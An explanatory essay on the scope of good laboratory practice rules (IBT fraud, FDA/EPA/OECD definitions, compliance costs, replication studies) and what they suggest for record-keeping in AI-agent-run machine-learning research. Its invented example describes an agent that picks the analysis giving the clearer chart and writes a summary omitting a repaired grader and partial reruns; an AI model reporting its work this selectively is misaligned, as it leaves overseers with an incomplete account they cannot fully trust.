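# Limiting Record-Keeping Rules to Decision-Relevant Studies: Good Laboratory Practice and Automated Machine-Learning Research

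## Good laboratory practice and machine-learning research run by AI agents

Good laboratory practice (GLP) is a set of legal rules on how laboratories plan, conduct, record, check, report and archive certain safety studies. These studies are nonclinical, meaning they test a drug, food additive, pesticide or other product on animals, cells or other laboratory systems, never on people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces one set of these rules and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces another. The rules require strict record-keeping, but only for studies whose results are meant for a regulator. They exempt the preliminary, exploratory studies that come before.

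AI agents do a growing share of machine-learning research. These agents are software systems built on large language models that can write code, run experiments and act on the results with limited human direction. They can produce experiments much faster than people can read them, so somebody has to decide how much record-keeping an experiment needs and who is responsible for it. Toxicologists and their regulators have used one answer, good laboratory practice, since 1979. Hardly anyone has proposed applying it to machine learning, so the comparison has to start from the laboratory rules themselves and from what the agents do.

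### Why the rules exist

FDA judges the safety of products largely from data supplied by the companies that sell them. Its reviewers use nonclinical studies to learn how toxic a substance is, what dose produces no observed harm, and what risks a human trial would carry. In the 1970s, FDA inspected the laboratories and, by the agency's account, found that some studies had not followed acceptable practice and that the data were not always good enough to assure a product's safety. The agency proposed rules in November 1976 and issued them on 22 December 1978, effective June 1979.

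The worst case was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) of Northbrook, Illinois, then the largest private testing laboratory in the country. IBT conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies for chemical companies, drug companies and government agencies, between 35% and 40% of all the tests done in private American laboratories. In April 1976 an FDA investigator, Adrian Gross, examined an IBT study of the drug naproxen and found its results unrealistic. He went to the laboratory and obtained the raw data, which repeatedly used an abbreviation he did not know, TBD/TDA, for animals whose bodies had decomposed too badly to examine.

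It later emerged that staff had replaced dead rats with live ones without recording the change. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, testified that his superior made up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals. Prosecutors charged that the report on a two-year study of an antibacterial soap ingredient listed animals as having spent 24 months on the test when many had spent far less, and that it understated the number of deaths. Clients also influenced the reports. Company papers that surfaced in later lawsuits show that a manager at Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, asked IBT to change "slightly tumorigenic" in a draft to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and that IBT's president agreed. In June 1977, during the investigation, IBT shredded internal documents. Its new president called this inadvertent.

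FDA auditors invalidated 618 of the 867 IBT studies they examined, or 71%. EPA spent seven years reviewing its own files and accepted only 16% of IBT's results as valid. A federal grand jury indicted four former officials in 1981, but the judge later granted the laboratory's founder a mistrial so that he could have heart surgery. In October 1983 a Chicago jury convicted the other three of mail fraud, and two of them also of making false statements to the government, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. Eleven days after the verdict, EPA (1983) announced its own GLP standards for pesticides and toxic substances, which it said it had proposed because of the IBT allegations. FDA's rules had a broader origin, since its officials had also questioned data from two other companies, G. D. Searle and Biometric Testing, before a Senate subcommittee in 1977.

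By then companies were selling some of the pesticides based on IBT's data, and EPA acknowledged that many of these went through lengthy retesting. The criminal case concerned four products, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that later tests elsewhere had proven them safe. Because of the false records, no one could tell whether the products were dangerous without repeating animal studies that take two years.

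### What a covered study has to carry

A covered study is one to which the full GLP duties apply. FDA defines these studies by purpose, as nonclinical studies that "support or are intended to support" an application for a research or marketing permit. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987), the amended text of the 1978 rule, sets out the duties, which arise roughly in this order.

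1. Approved protocol. Before work begins, someone writes down the objective of the study and all its methods, including the proposed statistics, and the sponsor approves the plan. Any later change goes into the file with a reason, a date and a signature.
2. Study director. The laboratory's management names one scientist who has overall responsibility for the study, from its technical conduct to the interpretation and reporting of the results. The director signs the protocol.
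3. Raw data. Staff record observations directly and promptly, with the date and the initials of whoever made the entry. A correction must leave the original entry readable and give the reason for the change.
4. Quality assurance inspection. A unit independent of the people running the study inspects the work at intervals, looks for unauthorised departures from the protocol and reports to management. The same unit keeps a master schedule of all the covered studies in the laboratory, which makes it hard for an unwelcome one to disappear.
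5. Signed final report. The director signs and dates the report, and the quality assurance unit adds a signed statement of when it inspected and when it reported its findings. The unit also checks the reported results against the raw data.
6. Archive. The laboratory keeps the protocol, raw data, specimens and report in an archive, under a named person, for a fixed period. The duty holds even for a covered study that the laboratory abandons.

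FDA backs all this with regular inspections and data audits, and it can disqualify a laboratory whose failures are serious enough.

Most of the duties address something that went wrong at IBT. An invented body weight has no dated and initialled entry behind it. Shredding a file is a breach, whatever the file contained. A sponsor who wants a softer phrase about tumours needs a study director willing to sign it and a quality assurance unit that fails to notice that the raw data contradict it. A determined forger can still succeed, because a written date is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. Prosecutors charged that a former IBT official, by then toxicology manager at Monsanto, had put a false date on an IBT study, two years too early. But under GLP a forger needs more people to go along and leaves more pairs of documents for an inspector to compare. A comparison of that kind, between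 a tidy report and an untidy data sheet, first exposed IBT.

Good laboratory practice rules add a good deal of work to every covered study, including those conducted honestly. About five years after the rules took effect, FDA (1984) proposed amendments to reduce the burden of compliance.

### One agent-run experiment, from question to result

Agent-run research is machine-learning research in which an AI agent chooses, codes, runs or analyses experiments with limited human direction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, uses a similar threshold, requiring that the system, not a person, select the next action within at least one stage of the research. The stages include finding an idea, reading the literature, designing and running experiments, analysing the results, and drafting and reviewing the manuscript.

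An invented but ordinary case shows where the records come from. A researcher at an AI company asks an agent whether adding examples of refusals to a model's training data makes the model less likely to help with harmful requests, and whether it also makes the model start refusing harmless ones. The agent searches earlier work and chooses a design with three mixtures of training data, five random seeds for each mixture, and two test sets. A seed is a number that fixes the random elements of training so that others can repeat it. The design requires 15 training runs and 30 evaluation runs, where a run is one execution of a training, evaluation or analysis job, even if it fails.

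Two training runs crash for lack of memory. The agent restarts them with a smaller batch size, which changes the experiment slightly. The scores for one mixture look odd, and the agent finds and fixes a fault in the grading code. It then repeats all ten evaluations for that mixture but not those for the other two. It analyses the results in two ways, keeps the analysis that gives the clearer chart and writes a one-page summary. The researcher reads the summary, finds it sensible and forwards it to the colleagues who decide how the company will train its next model. The chart shows six averages, but the agent made 59 runs to produce it: 17 for training, 40 for evaluation and 2 for analysis.

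Nothing in this story is fraud, but a reader of the summary would still want to know about the repaired grader. In a well-equipped company, someone could probably find out. Ordinary software can store each job's code version, data, settings, seeds and error messages, and the agent's transcript contains the researcher's prompt and the commands that followed. Linking these to the chart creates a provenance record, which connects a result to the code, data, model, settings and actions that produced it. Attempt accounting also requires a list of every run made on the question, including those that crashed, were repeated or were discarded. The second analysis, which did not reach the page, would appear only in that list.

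Sign-off is harder to assign. It is a named person's recorded acceptance of responsibility for a plan, a result or a report, so the agent cannot provide it. The researcher is the obvious study director, but she approved no protocol and saw none of the choices about batch size, grading or analysis. If she signs, she vouches for decisions she did not know were needed. An engineer who maintains the computing platform could vouch that the logs are complete, but not that the comparison was fair. The head of the team that receives the page could take responsibility for relying on it. A colleague outside the project could check the page against the logs, as a quality assurance unit would, if given the time.

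Published systems seldom give an outsider enough material to do such a check. Ding and colleagues used the papers behind 24 working research systems to record what each had released. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. According to the survey, this missing material can hide a weak baseline, a run nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. The sample is small, and five of the systems come from neighbouring fields such as chemistry. Still, what a team has released is a fairly plain matter of fact, and the two people who classified the papers agreed on it more often than on how autonomous a system was or how it selected its results.

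Automation itself does not cause the gap. The "Robot Scientist" programme, which automated experiments in yeast genetics two decades ago, logged its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form so that people could audit each claim. Agents built on language models share much of that programme's ambition, but Ding and colleagues' evidence suggests that they keep less complete records.

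### How much of the research agents now do

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated its research and development tasks on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that AL0 means no AI involvement. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AL5 means full autonomy with no human in the loop. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic reported no measured area at AL5. AL4 comes closest to agent-run research, and the invented experiment would be at that level.

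Anthropic compiled the index itself from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company also conceded that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

OpenAI has been less specific. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes a change in the pace of progress to "the increasing contribution of AI to its own development", but is mostly about a different measure, how well a model predicts text. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028. That statement doesn't include the share of work that agents do today.

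One outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express' account of the findings, people remained in control and the gain came largely from researchers using the models as assistants, with "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. These findings are in slight tension with the 26% figure, but both can be right because that figure is a share of tasks, not of the speed-up, and few of the tasks that agents lead may matter much.

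Outsiders will have trouble settling this question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. They may have been the right decision, but they leave the public with the study's conclusions and little of its raw data, and no agency like FDA has the legal power to inspect the rest.

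A company that wanted to bring the GLP duties into its own research could not sensibly apply them all to every run. The invented experiment would need 59 approved protocols and 59 signed reports, even though two of the jobs ran out of memory, and Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. But if the company applied the duties to no runs, its most serious decisions would rest on pages like the one the researcher forwarded. It therefore has to decide which runs the full duties should cover.

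GLP applies its record-keeping rules according to a study's purpose, and a company could adapt that test to machine learning in several ways. It might apply the rules only to decision-relevant runs, meaning those that someone uses, or intends to use, as evidence for a specified decision, most naturally whether to deploy a model. It might instead apply them to research that bears on safety, or to research it intends to publish. The refusal experiment is a difficult case for all three criteria because it began as one person's curiosity about a data mixture and became evidence for how to train the next model only after every run had finished.

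## Which studies good laboratory practice covers

Two provisions set the test of purpose in FDA's rule. Section 58.1 limits the rule to studies that support, or are intended to support, an application. Section 58.3(d) defines a nonclinical laboratory study as an experiment, on live animals or something simpler such as cells, that examines a product "prospectively in test systems under laboratory conditions" to determine its safety.

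Together the provisions cover a study only if it meets four conditions: FDA regulates the product, the study is a prospective experiment, its purpose is to determine safety, and someone intends the results to support an application. A study that fails any one of these is exempt, even if it takes two years and uses hundreds of animals.

The wording is short, and laboratories had many questions about it, which FDA answered in two collections. *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report, Aug 1979* (1979) came out of briefings in Washington, Chicago and San Francisco the month before the rules took effect, where about 800 people asked some 300 questions. *1981 Questions & Answers* (1981) drew on two more years of letters, telephone calls and meetings. FDA wanted its inspectors to review it before they visited a laboratory.

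### The four conditions

FDA calls the thing being tested a test article. It can be a drug, a food or colour additive, a biological product such as a vaccine, a medical device, an electronic product or anything else covered by the statutes FDA enforces. Whether the GLP rules apply can therefore depend on the agency's jurisdiction. In 1979, for example, FDA did not apply them to safety tests of animal biological products sold across state lines, because the Department of Agriculture regulated those products. It did apply them to tests of animal biological products sold within a single state, which counted as new animal drugs.

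In a prospective experiment, the laboratory gives the test article to a test system (an animal, plant, microorganism or part of one) and then observes the effect. Reviewing the records of animals that received a drug years ago would not qualify. The definition also excludes trials in people and field trials in animals, which FDA likened to clinical trials.

The safety condition excludes much ordinary drug research. GLP does not apply to animal experiments that test whether a drug is likely to work, even if the staff note a few side effects. It also does not apply to tests of whether a device functions, or to basic exploratory studies of whether a substance has any use or what its physical and chemical characteristics are.

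A study is connected to a regulator's decision when it is intended to support an application. The rule lists 21 kinds of application, petition and similar filing. Safety studies on cosmetics are exempt because companies can sell cosmetics without a marketing permit. FDA added, however, that GLP was good quality control and that every laboratory should strive for it. A multinational company that develops a product for one foreign market, and never intends to apply to FDA, may run even long-term toxicity studies outside GLP. A company may also study an approved drug outside GLP if the study is for use in advertising.

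Whether GLP covers a safety test on a human vaccine depends on the test's purpose, even if the procedure and the animals are identical. GLP covers safety tests done before the manufacturer has a licence, because they establish the vaccine's basic safety profile and support the licence application. After licensing, the manufacturer still tests each batch for safety before release, but FDA regards those tests as quality control and exempts them. When a commenter later questioned whether GLP should apply to batch-release tests on a product still under investigation, FDA replied in its 1987 amendments that it did, because before licensing even these tests served to establish safety and support an application.

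### Why duration does not matter

FDA's rule on good laboratory practice (GLP) covers short tests, even those that a laboratory completes within 14 days. Ten people who commented on the 1976 proposal had asked the agency to limit GLP to long-term toxicity studies in animals. FDA refused, and explained why in the preamble to the final rule, published in the Federal Register (1978). A test of the median lethal dose, the dose that kills half the animals, is short, but it can form part of the basis for approving a food additive or for letting researchers give an experimental drug to people.

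At the 1979 briefings, someone asked about a company that runs an acute oral toxicity study, which looks for the prompt effects of a substance given by mouth, then a 90-day study, then a two-year study. The question was whether only the two-year study needs to follow GLP. FDA answered no, saying that each study "should be considered in terms of its purpose", regardless of its duration or complexity.

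Suppose the company gives each of twelve compounds to rats by mouth and drops the ten that do the most harm. This acute test is exempt because it is a screen. The company then chooses one of the two remaining compounds and repeats the test, with the same strain of rat and the same doses, to tell FDA how much of the compound is dangerous. The second test supports a safety claim, so all the GLP duties apply, from the approved protocol to the archive, even though the two experiments might look the same.

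The distinction makes sense given who is harmed by a mistake. A bad screen may lead the company to drop a good compound, or to advance a harmful one into covered tests that have a fair chance of exposing it. A bad result from a covered test goes to a regulator who may have nothing else to check it against. FDA did not put the argument in these terms, but it fits the cases.

FDA's answers on metabolism studies, which trace how a body breaks down a substance, follow the same pattern. GLP applies when the animal is a cow that people will eat, because the study shows what drug residue will remain in the meat. For most other drugs, the study is part of ordinary pharmacology and is exempt.

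A study's duration did affect how often it had to be inspected. Under the 1978 rule, the quality assurance unit had to inspect a study every three months if it lasted more than six months, but could inspect a shorter study at any intervals adequate to protect its integrity.

If an AI company copied this part of GLP, a run's duties would depend on how the company meant to use the result, not on how many chips or weeks the run had used, since size is a poor guide to what depends on a result. A ten-minute evaluation would carry the full duties if someone meant to rely on it in releasing a model, but a month of training to try out a new architecture would carry none of them.

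### Range-finding and baseline studies

Before a two-year study starts, the laboratory has to choose its doses. Doses that are too high kill the animals early, and doses that are too low may miss a real effect. A range-finding study is a preliminary experiment, usually short, that helps with this choice or identifies the kind of harm the main study should look for. It nearly meets the definition because it prospectively measures the toxicity of a regulated product, but FDA exempts it if the laboratory has properly labelled it "range-finding", "preliminary pilot study" or something similar. Inspectors usually don't examine such a study, though they may do so to judge how the laboratory operates. The company must still submit it with its application.

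The label matters because a study's purpose depends on somebody's intentions, which an inspector cannot see. FDA added the word "intended" to the final rule with the same difficulty in mind. According to the preamble in the Federal Register, the word helps make clear in advance whether a study must comply and whether it belongs on the laboratory's master schedule.

A label is weak evidence on its own, because it is easy to add, the party that benefits from it writes it, and FDA's answer did not specify when it had to be applied. The label gets most of its credibility from the other duties. A laboratory that relabeled an unwelcome covered study as a pilot afterward would have to explain why the study was already on the master schedule and had an approved protocol. Relabeling a pilot as a covered study would be just as hard to explain, since nobody would have approved a protocol before the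 work began. Without dated records like these, a company could wait for the result before deciding whether to call the study a pilot.

A laboratory that plans to use a new strain of rat may first run a baseline study to learn how often untreated rats of that strain develop tumours. It keeps the rats in the same rooms and examines them by the same methods as in a safety study, and it may eventually send the data to FDA. FDA ruled in 1981 that GLP did not cover such a study, because a nonclinical laboratory study generally involves a test article and a baseline study has none. But FDA still recommended GLP, since the laboratory might later use the data to interpret a covered study. If 8% of the treated rats in a covered study have tumours, the test article is a more likely cause when the usual rate is 1% than when it is 7%. By recommending GLP, FDA in effect admitted that the definition leaves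 out studies that can affect how a covered study is interpreted.

### How duties follow the data

Different firms may examine the animals' eyes, read their heart traces, prepare tissue slides and do the statistics for a single covered study. In 1981 FDA held that GLP covers these subcontractors to the extent that they contribute to the study. The sponsor has to tell them that GLP applies, because a firm that receives blood samples may not know what they are for.

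The phrase "to the extent" keeps the burden small. An analytical laboratory that measures a drug's concentration for a covered study must apply GLP to the procedures, people and parts of the laboratory involved, but the rest of its business need not change. If FDA inspects, it examines only the records and staff involved in producing the data on that substance.

The same reasoning applies inside a company. In response to a question in 1979, FDA said its inspectors would not visit a basic research division that was separate from the company's toxicology division, provided that the research division performed no service for the safety-testing unit. If the research division's chemists check for the toxicologists how evenly a drug has mixed into the rats' feed, that check becomes part of the evidence about the dose the animals received. The chemists' records of it should then meet the GLP standard,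 even though they work in a research division.

Universities asked for an exemption because they mostly do basic research. FDA replied that the rules already excluded basic research on drugs, so the exemption would free only the safety testing that universities did under contract. They did a significant amount of this testing, and FDA inspectors had found significant levels of noncompliance there. FDA did not exempt foreign laboratories either. It cannot inspect them without their consent, but it said it would refuse studies from any laboratory that withheld consent.

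GLP applies to the chemical procedures that measure how much of a drug is in the feed or the blood, but not to the work of developing those procedures or the trials that confirm that a method measures the drug correctly in animal tissue. A measurement covered by GLP can therefore depend on a validation that is exempt. If the validation is wrong, the error enters the study without any breach of GLP rules, and the quality assurance unit may have no reason to notice.

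In machine learning, a close counterpart to the assay is the grader, the code that scores a model's answers. The agent had to repair its grader partway through the refusal experiment. A company that copied FDA's exemption for method development would exempt the building and testing of graders from the full duties. This would probably be a mistake, because a toxicologist often uses an assay that other laboratories have used for years, whereas an agent may write a grader and rely on it the same day.

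### Why FDA exempted exploratory work

FDA wrote in the preamble that the rules exist to protect the quality of the data on which it bases its decisions. It exempted exploratory safety studies and range-finding experiments because they are never meant to be the basis for an approval. The exemption applies even when a company has to include these studies in its application.

The paragraphs on scope omit two other arguments FDA could have made, that paperwork would slow down discovery and that scientists need room to make mistakes in private. Where the preamble discusses cost, FDA accepted that the rules would make testing more expensive and held that better assurance of the data was worth the money.

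FDA used the same principle to reject most requests for other exemptions. More than 20 comments sought one for a class of products, such as medical devices. FDA answered that nobody had shown why assurance of safety was less desirable for one class than for another. Some commenters wanted the rule to list the types of study it covered. FDA thought such a list would be cumbersome and might omit a type of study that became important later. Its example was laboratory tests on cells and tissues, which it did not then use in its decisions but included in the rule because they might become important indicators of safety. FDA did give examples of exempt work in the preamble, including basic research, studies of how a drug acts and studies to develop new methods in toxicology, but warned that the examples were not complete.

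Three commenters wanted GLP to apply to studies that challenge an application as well as to those that support one. FDA agreed in principle that all nonclinical studies should produce sound data, but it kept the rule focused on studies offered in support. It reasoned that a technically poor study can never show that a product is free of risk, though it may still reveal an unsuspected hazard. For example, a report that a drug damaged the liver is worth following up even if the records are untidy, but a report of no damage needs records good enough to show that the laboratory would have noticed it.

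### The EPA and OECD definitions

FDA's definition is the narrowest of three that matter internationally. The other two come from EPA and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries whose GLP principles guide many national rules. FDA (2004) compares the three in a chart, which uses EPA's rules for toxic substances.

| | FDA | EPA | OECD |
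|---|---|---|---|
| What the study is meant to find out | Safety of a product | Effects, metabolism, environmental and chemical fate, residues, some efficacy, other characteristics | Properties, safety or both |
| Where it takes place | Laboratory | Laboratory or the environment | Laboratory, greenhouse or field |
| Link to a regulator | Supports an application for a permit | Responds to a test rule or a testing agreement | Goes to a regulatory authority |
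| Exploratory work | Exempt if it looks for potential utility or for physical and chemical characteristics | Exempt if it looks for the potential utility of a substance or a test method | No separate exemption |

EPA's definition is wider than FDA's because EPA's decisions depend on what a chemical does in a river or a field as well as what it does to a rat. Its test systems therefore include soil and water with nothing living in them. An experiment on how quickly a chemical breaks down in soil can be a covered study at EPA, though it falls outside FDA's definition. In 1989 EPA extended its rules for toxic substances to field testing, according to the abstract of *Good Laboratory Practice Standards; Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (1989). EPA's definition covers efficacy studies only where its pesticide rules require a company to submit proof that a product works.

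EPA's policy is less strict for some other data that companies submit under the toxic substances law. It considers data produced outside GLP insufficient unless the submitter can show, with additional information, that they are reliable and adequate.

The OECD principles define a study as an experiment intended for submission to a regulatory authority. This definition excludes screens that a company runs for its own purposes, so the principles need no explicit exemption for exploratory research and contain none. They cover cosmetics, which FDA leaves out, but allow national legislation to make exceptions. The same safety test on a face cream could therefore fall under GLP in one country and outside it in another.

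Good laboratory practice (GLP) may cover only safety studies or extend to studies of almost any property of a chemical, depending on what the authority has to decide. But all three bodies exclude a company's early search for a useful substance and tie the duties to evidence that a regulator will receive. Whether a regulator will receive the evidence seems to matter more to what GLP covers than whether the study concerns safety.

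### The 2016 proposal

In August 2016 FDA proposed to rewrite the rules, including their scope. The new text would have named toxicity studies alongside safety studies, partly because FDA had come to regulate tobacco products, which it could hardly test for safety and could only compare by toxicity. The proposal also added veterinary devices and replaced "applications for research or marketing permits" with the broader "applications and submissions". The new list of 35 applications and submissions included the premarket notification, or 510(k), in which a company tells FDA about a medical device it plans to sell. In 1979 FDA had said that GLP did not apply to the data in these notifications.

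FDA also asked for comment on whether to extend GLP to the main efficacy studies conducted under its Animal Rule, but did not propose doing so. That rule lets FDA approve a drug against a threat such as a nerve agent or a lethal virus on the basis of animal studies, because exposing people to the threat to test the drug would be unethical. Animal efficacy studies are usually exempt from GLP, and human trials later supply the evidence. Under the Animal Rule, approval relies on the animal studies themselves, so the extension fits FDA's own reasons for having a boundary. FDA acknowledged that some GLP requirements might not suit laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

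Drug companies disliked much of FDA's proposal. Brennan (2017), in *Pharma Companies Take Issue With FDA Proposal to Overhaul Nonclinical Study Regulations*, reported that Pfizer welcomed several of the changes but objected to the scope. Novartis complained that the wording seemed to leave no studies of drug safety or efficacy exempt once a drug left early discovery, and said it was unclear whether dose-range-finding studies would now have to follow GLP. Celgene took the proposal to cover efficacy studies, laboratory screens and range-finding studies, and argued that this would add paperwork and delay with no benefit. The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO (2017), also asked FDA to clarify the scope.

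Novartis had reason to ask about the proposal's scope, although FDA had not proposed to cover range-finding studies and had kept the exemption for basic exploratory work. FDA also planned to restructure the sentence containing that exemption because people often misinterpreted it. But FDA said in the proposal that GLP should apply to any study in the expanded scope that a company conducts with the intent that it "may support" an application or submission. Almost any toxicity study on a promising drug may support an application one day. On a strict reading, a company could therefore no longer use the distinction between studies it has to send FDA and studies it wants FDA to rely on.

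The comment period closed in January 2017, and FDA does not appear to have finalized the proposal. The April 2023 edition of the regulations still had the old scope, and FDA had last amended its definitions section in 2002. In November 2023, the agency asked to extend its existing clearance to collect information under the rules, in *Good Laboratory Practice Requirements for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023). FDA's web page *Definitions* still gives the older definition of a study, including the original wording of the exemption for basic exploratory work.

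## What the exemption saves and how reliable exempt research is

Celgene complained of paperwork with no benefit, which was a claim about both cost and reliability. Both parts are hard to check, because hardly anyone has measured what the GLP duties cost and exempt studies leave few records to audit. The best evidence on reliability comes from attempts to reproduce the results of published laboratory research, mostly on cancer.

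### What the duties cost

Someone at the 1979 briefings asked how the rules had affected the cost of toxicology studies. FDA had no estimate of its own, so it passed on one from the president of a large contract laboratory. He had said that the cost of a chronic rat study, which doses the animals for most of their lives, had risen in three years from about $80,000 to around $250,000. He attributed half of the increase to GLP, 30% to the larger numbers of animals in newer protocols and 20% to inflation. By his estimate, GLP added about $85,000, or a third of the new price.

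This is a weak source. The president gave round numbers about his own trade, and a laboratory that has tripled its price has a reason to blame a new regulation. FDA did not name him or show how he reached his figures. The rules were also new, so much of what he counted was probably the cost of preparing for them, some of which a laboratory pays only once.

American agencies have to estimate how much time their record-keeping rules take, and FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2023) lists the estimates for each GLP duty. For 300 respondents, the agency expected 517,849 hours of reporting and 786,308 hours of record-keeping a year.

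| Duty | Hours a year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 499,774 | 38% |
| Retention of records | 294,255 | 23% |
| Quality assurance, including its signed statement | 291,001 | 22% |
| Protocols | 150,878 | 12% |
| Everything else | 68,249 | 5% |

The Federal Register (2026) listed a new notice on the same subject on 30 April 2026. PRIA's summary of it, *FDA Requests Comments on Lab Study Info Collection Process* (2026), gives the same two totals. The totals are rough. In 2023 FDA said it relied on experience and "informal communications with respondents". It also assumed that each respondent produces about 60 final reports a year but only 15 protocols, although every covered study needs one of each.

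Taken at face value, the estimates come to about 72 hours for each final report. At the wage rates in FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies; Proposed Rule* (2016), an analysis of the proposal's economic impact, that time would cost roughly $4,600, far below $85,000 even before adjusting for inflation. A chronic study is one of the longest that GLP covers, whereas the 72-hour average includes many short studies, and FDA counted only labor, not capital or operating costs.

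In its 2016 analysis, FDA estimated that the duties it proposed to add would cost between $34.4 million and $69.3 million a year, with an average of $51.9 million. These figures exclude the cost of duties already in force. The largest single item, $10.5 million, was for documenting the approval of protocols and their amendments. The upper estimate of the annual costs is about double the lower one, which looks more like a margin for error than a measurement. FDA could not quantify the benefits and asked the public for data.

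A company that runs a range-finding study outside GLP saves less than 72 hours, because it still plans the study, keeps some records and writes something up. It avoids all of the quality assurance work, which accounts for about 16 of those hours. FDA's figures cover only studies done under the rules, so they don't include a total for what the exemption saves.

These figures do give a sense of scale for machine learning. As a single covered study, the refusal experiment would require about nine working days of paperwork, minus any that software could do. If the company treated each of the 59 runs as a separate study, the paperwork would exceed 4,200 hours, about what FDA expects an average respondent to spend in a year.

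### How often findings hold up

Drug companies were among the first to warn about the reliability of exempt research. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) describes how, over a decade, scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm the findings of 53 papers they regarded as landmarks before the company built on them. They confirmed six, or 11%. A finding failed if it was not robust enough to drive a drug-development programme. Bayer reported a success rate of 25% in a similar exercise.

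Amgen had picked papers that claimed something new, which are probably wrong more often than most. The two companies' reports are the best-known reports of irreproducible research, but according to *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*, neither disclosed which effects the company had tested, how it had chosen them, its methods or its data, so no one could check or reproduce the work.

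The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to openly repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. Its team submitted the protocols and planned analyses to peer review before starting work, and completed 50 experiments from 23 of the papers. Those experiments tested 158 effects, such as a treatment shrinking tumours or prolonging survival.

Scientists have no agreed test of whether a replication has succeeded, so Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, used seven. Five of them worked both for positive results and for null results, where the original scientists had seen no meaningful effect:

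- The new result was statistically significant in the same direction as the original, or not significant if the original was null.
- The original effect fell inside the 95% confidence interval of the new one.
- The new effect fell inside the 95% confidence interval of the original.
- The new effect fell inside the wider range that the original result predicted for a repeat.
- The two sets of data, pooled, still supported the original conclusion.

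Of the 112 effects the team could score this way, 51 (46%) passed at least three of the five tests. Null results met that standard much more often (12 of 15) than positive ones (39 of 97).

On the separate measures, 79% of the positive effects pointed in the same direction as the originals, though chance alone would produce 50%. Of the positive effects with numerical results, only 43% were statistically significant in the same direction. Errington and colleagues would have expected about 87% if the original findings had been right. The median effect was 85% smaller than the original. An effect that shrinks this much can still be real, but a company that had planned a drug around the original estimate would have expected far too large an effect.

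The team looked for signs that the replicating laboratories were at fault, but success did not consistently depend on who ran the replication, whether the original scientists had shared their materials, or how well they had answered questions. Still, a failed replication does not disprove a finding, and the 50 finished experiments are not a random sample of the 193, because the team had to abandon experiments that proved too slow, too costly or impossible.

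Other fields have had similar trouble. Errington and colleagues cite a programme that repeated 12 studies of spinal cord injury and clearly replicated two. They also cite an institute that tested more than 100 potential drugs for the nerve disease ALS in a mouse model in which earlier research had reported benefits, and found no benefit from any of them. Eight of the drugs had already failed in clinical trials, which cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of people. Exempt research can therefore lead to patients receiving a drug in a trial, even if it may never be the basis for an approval.

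All this evidence is about studies of how a disease works or whether a treatment helps, which GLP mostly exempts. The cancer project did not repeat companies' range-finding studies or toxicity screens. It also had no comparison group of covered studies, so its results do not prove that covered studies replicate better.

### What GLP would have prevented

Some of the cancer laboratories' failures were failures of record-keeping, or at least looked that way from outside. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's attempt to plan its 193 experiments. The data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for four of them, and for 68% the team could not get any data even after asking. No paper described an experiment fully enough for another laboratory to repeat it, and some omitted the number of cells injected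 into each mouse. One laboratory answered a request for details by saying it had used "a standard procedure". For about a third of the experiments, the original scientists either did not reply or were no help.

GLP would have helped here by ensuring that the details were recorded in protocols and archives. But the replication team also needed access to those details, and GLP opens records to FDA's inspectors, not to rival laboratories. Some of the scientists who refused to share may already have had excellent notebooks.

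The original papers for the project's 15 animal experiments, which covered 36 effects, reported few design safeguards. None of the experiments reported blinding, which keeps staff from knowing which animals had the treatment. One reported assigning animals to groups at random, and none reported calculating in advance how many animals it needed. FDA's rule requires a protocol to describe how the study will control bias, so a study director would at least have had to write something down, but the rule doesn't set a standard for what is good enough.

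The quality assurance unit does not fill this gap. It checks whether the work followed the protocol, so an experiment with too few rats and no blinding can pass if that is what the protocol called for. The unit's check of the final report is also limited. Because a long study can contain several hundred thousand observations, FDA said at the 1979 briefings that the unit could trace a random sample of the reported results back to the raw data. FDA set no minimum level of accuracy. It also did not expect the unit to recheck the calculations, which the scientists should already have checked.

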